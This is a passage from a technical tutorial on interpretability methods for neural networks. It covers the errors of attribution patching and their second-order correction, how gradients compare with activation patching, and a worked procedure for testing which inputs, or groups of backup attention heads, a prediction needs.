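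We also cannot combine patching results to show that an input was necessary. Suppose an input x feeds two components, h₁ = x and h₂ = 1 − x, and the output is h₁ + h₂. Changing x changes h₁, and patching h₁ alone changes the output. But changing x leaves the output at 1, because the changes in h₁ and h₂ cancel. Mueller argues that such cases should be common in neural networks, so a claim about an input requires intervening on that input.

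Patching every component separately takes one run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass. Let M(a) be the output score as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the change that patching makes to a. The true effect and its estimate are

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

This is the first-order estimate from before, applied to an internal state. To find its error, let m(t) = M(a + tδ), so that t runs from 0 before the patch to 1 after it. Integration by parts gives

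m(1) − m(0) = m′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) m″(t) dt

The term m′(0) is the estimate, so the integral is the error. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of M. Then m″(t) is δᵀHδ, with H taken at a + tδ. If H kept its starting value throughout, the integral would be half of δᵀHδ. The error is therefore

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where the remainder comes from changes in H along the way. If H changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance, the remainder is at most L₃|δ|³/6. Halving the patch cuts the quadratic term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth.

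If the output is a², patching a from 3 to 1 changes it by 1 − 9 = −8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is 6 × (−2) = −12. The second derivative is 2, so the quadratic term is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4. Adding this to the estimate gives exactly −8, because the second derivative of a² is constant.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, used this formula to find out why attribution patching fails. They found that most of the error comes from the curvature of everything downstream of the component. Earlier corrections had relied on local curvature, which is the curvature of the component's own activation function. The downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature made them worse.

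They instead computed the quadratic term for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass. For large patches, they divided the change into several small steps and corrected each one. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Gradient estimate | Single correction | Correction in five steps |
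|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, completing names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, completing names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works well on name completion in two of the models but barely helps on factual recall. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that the single correction overshot and doubled the error.

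A single correction can fail when the function saturates. When x in 1 − exp(−5x) goes from 1 to 0, adding the quadratic term raises the predicted fall only from 0.034 to 0.118, far short of the true 0.993. Splitting the change into five equal steps and including the quadratic term in each gives 0.867, because the later steps start where the function is steeper.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the quadratic term divided by the size of the estimate. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but only 27th by its gradient estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. Its warning score was 1.32, above their threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The score is less useful for redundant inputs. For example, all the derivatives of min(1, x₁ + x₂) are zero at (1, 1). Zhang and Wang flag any estimate of exactly zero by convention, but the correction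 leaves this one at zero.

For a single suspicious component, patching it directly is better than using the five-step correction. Patching a head takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer, while the correction takes ten backward passes for each head and prompt. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) therefore use part of the computing time for real patches. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so the median error in a small sample of patched components can be used to correct the other estimates. This lowered the error by up to 26 percent compared with using the same time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

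### Measured agreement between gradients and patching

Gradients are a much better substitute for patching in some models than in others. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the two methods in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions, for instance by changing "left" to "right" or deleting the text. They then replaced internal states with those from runs on the original instruction and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed.

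The correlation between the gradient estimates and the patching effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 (not significantly different from zero, p = 0.49) for π0.5. Someone who had checked the gradients only on GR00T N1.7 would have had good reason to trust them, but would have been wrong to trust them for π0.5.

The gradient failed most clearly on instructions with reversed directions. In four layers of π0.5, it predicted almost no effect or a slightly positive one, while patching had a strongly negative effect. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, which was still not significant. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers between the patch and the output, but they patched only some of the layers, and the two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

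Agreement among attribution methods can't replace this kind of check. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored features inside GPT-2 small with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. The methods' rankings correlated at 0.42–0.80 with each other but at most 0.28 with the measured size of the features' effects. Part of this gap is expected, because the scores were computed for a separate classifier trained on the features, while the interventions measured effects on GPT-2's own output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that predictions from a language model's own gradients had the right sign far more often than predictions from such a classifier.

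Researchers should patch a sample of components in the model they are studying and compare the results with the gradient estimates before relying on the remaining estimates.

### A step-by-step test of necessity

A test of which inputs a prediction needed can combine gradients with interventions:

1. State the output, the input variables and the replacement value.
2. Compute the gradient once and use it to estimate the effect of replacing each input.
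3. Replace the inputs with the largest estimated effects, singly and in groups.
4. Do the same with some low-gradient inputs as controls.
5. Repeat the replacements with other values.
6. Repeat the test in a second representation, chosen in advance.

Suppose a network has four inputs and computes the score

f = 2 × min(1, x₁ + x₂) + x₃

It does not use x₄ and outputs "yes" if the score is at least 1.5. In the data, each input is 0 or 1 equally often, and x₁ always equals x₂. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the score is 3 and the output is "yes".

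For the first step, we test the effect on the answer, use 0 as the replacement value and also record the score. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows why a continuous score is useful. GPT-2 small got 0 percent of a set of sums right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, but the probability of the correct answer could still fall. We should also check that the program replaces the intended variable. Huang found code that was supposed to switch off one attention head but acted after the network had mixed the heads together. The effects measured with this code had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads.

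The gradient is (0, 0, 1, 0), so the screen selects only x₃. Setting x₃ to 0 lowers the score to 2, but the answer is still "yes". If we stopped here, we would conclude that the network needs none of its inputs.

The controls show that this is wrong. Setting only x₁, x₂ or x₄ to 0 does not change the score. Of the six possible pairs, only setting x₁ and x₂ to 0 together changes the answer, by lowering the score to 1. These two inputs are therefore jointly necessary, although each has a gradient of zero.

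Controls also show how much replacement changes the output no matter which part of the input is replaced. If replacing randomly chosen patches of a photograph changes the answer as often as replacing the highlighted ones, as it did for the ResNet, the test doesn't show that the highlighted patches matter more. Huang chose five heads using half of the data and tested them on the other half. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five.

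Changing the replacement value for x₁ and x₂ gives a different answer each time:

| Replacement for x₁ and x₂ | How often the answer changes |
|---|---|
| Both set to 0 | always |
| Both set to their mean, 0.5 | never |
| Each drawn separately from the data | a quarter of the time |
| Both drawn from the same example | half the time |

Replacing both inputs with their means has no effect because 0.5 + 0.5 still reaches the maximum, though neither input is ever 0.5 in the data. Drawing the two values separately can also produce pairs that never occur, such as (0, 1). Drawing both from the same example avoids unnatural pairs, so it is the best guide to what would happen with other real values. Reporting only that the inputs are "jointly necessary" would hide these differences.

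We can again use the sum and difference of x₁ and x₂ as the second representation. Setting the sum to 0 then finds the pair in a single test, though the gradient screen still misses it.

Choosing the second representation in advance matters because a search for the coordinate with the largest effect can mislead. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied methods that learn which direction of an internal state to patch. In one small language model, patching a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. This can happen because, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a total effect of 1 can consist of 3 from one part and −2 from the rest. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz stopped rewarding larger effects during training.

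### What the test can miss

The test can prove that a group of inputs was necessary relative to a particular replacement, but not that an input was unnecessary in general, because replacing it with an untested value or as part of a larger group might still change the answer. The test also doesn't show how the network combined the inputs.

Testing every group of inputs would show which groups the output depends on for one replacement value, but the number of groups roughly doubles with each added input. Four inputs have 15 groups, twenty have about a million, and a photograph cut into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹. Testing all pairs of patches takes 19,110 runs, and testing all triples takes about 1.2 million. Tests of pairs and triples would still miss a set of four patches if any one of them is enough to preserve the output, because the output changes only when all four are replaced.

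Large groups of backups do occur inside language models. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads normally supply the name. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads took over. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects added together.

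Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. In the small example, these measurements don't distinguish x₂ from x₄. To find such backups, they remove a known group, test every other component again and look for effects that have grown. Once x₁ is gone, removing x₂ lowers the score by 2, while removing x₄ still has no effect. In GPT-2, this method scored 0.941 at separating the backup heads from the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that examined only the intact model, a gradient method, scored 0.665. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of components, but researchers must already know the first group.

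We can work backwards without already knowing a group. We replace all the inputs at once, then restore them one at a time, undoing any restoration that brings back the original answer. In the example, restoring x₄ and then x₃ leaves the answer at "no", while restoring either x₂ or x₁ brings back "yes", so x₁ and x₂ stay replaced. For 196 patches, this takes 197 runs. If replacing more inputs never brings back the original answer, the inputs that stay replaced are jointly necessary, and no smaller group among them is. But the procedure finds only one such group, and restoring the inputs in a different order may find another.
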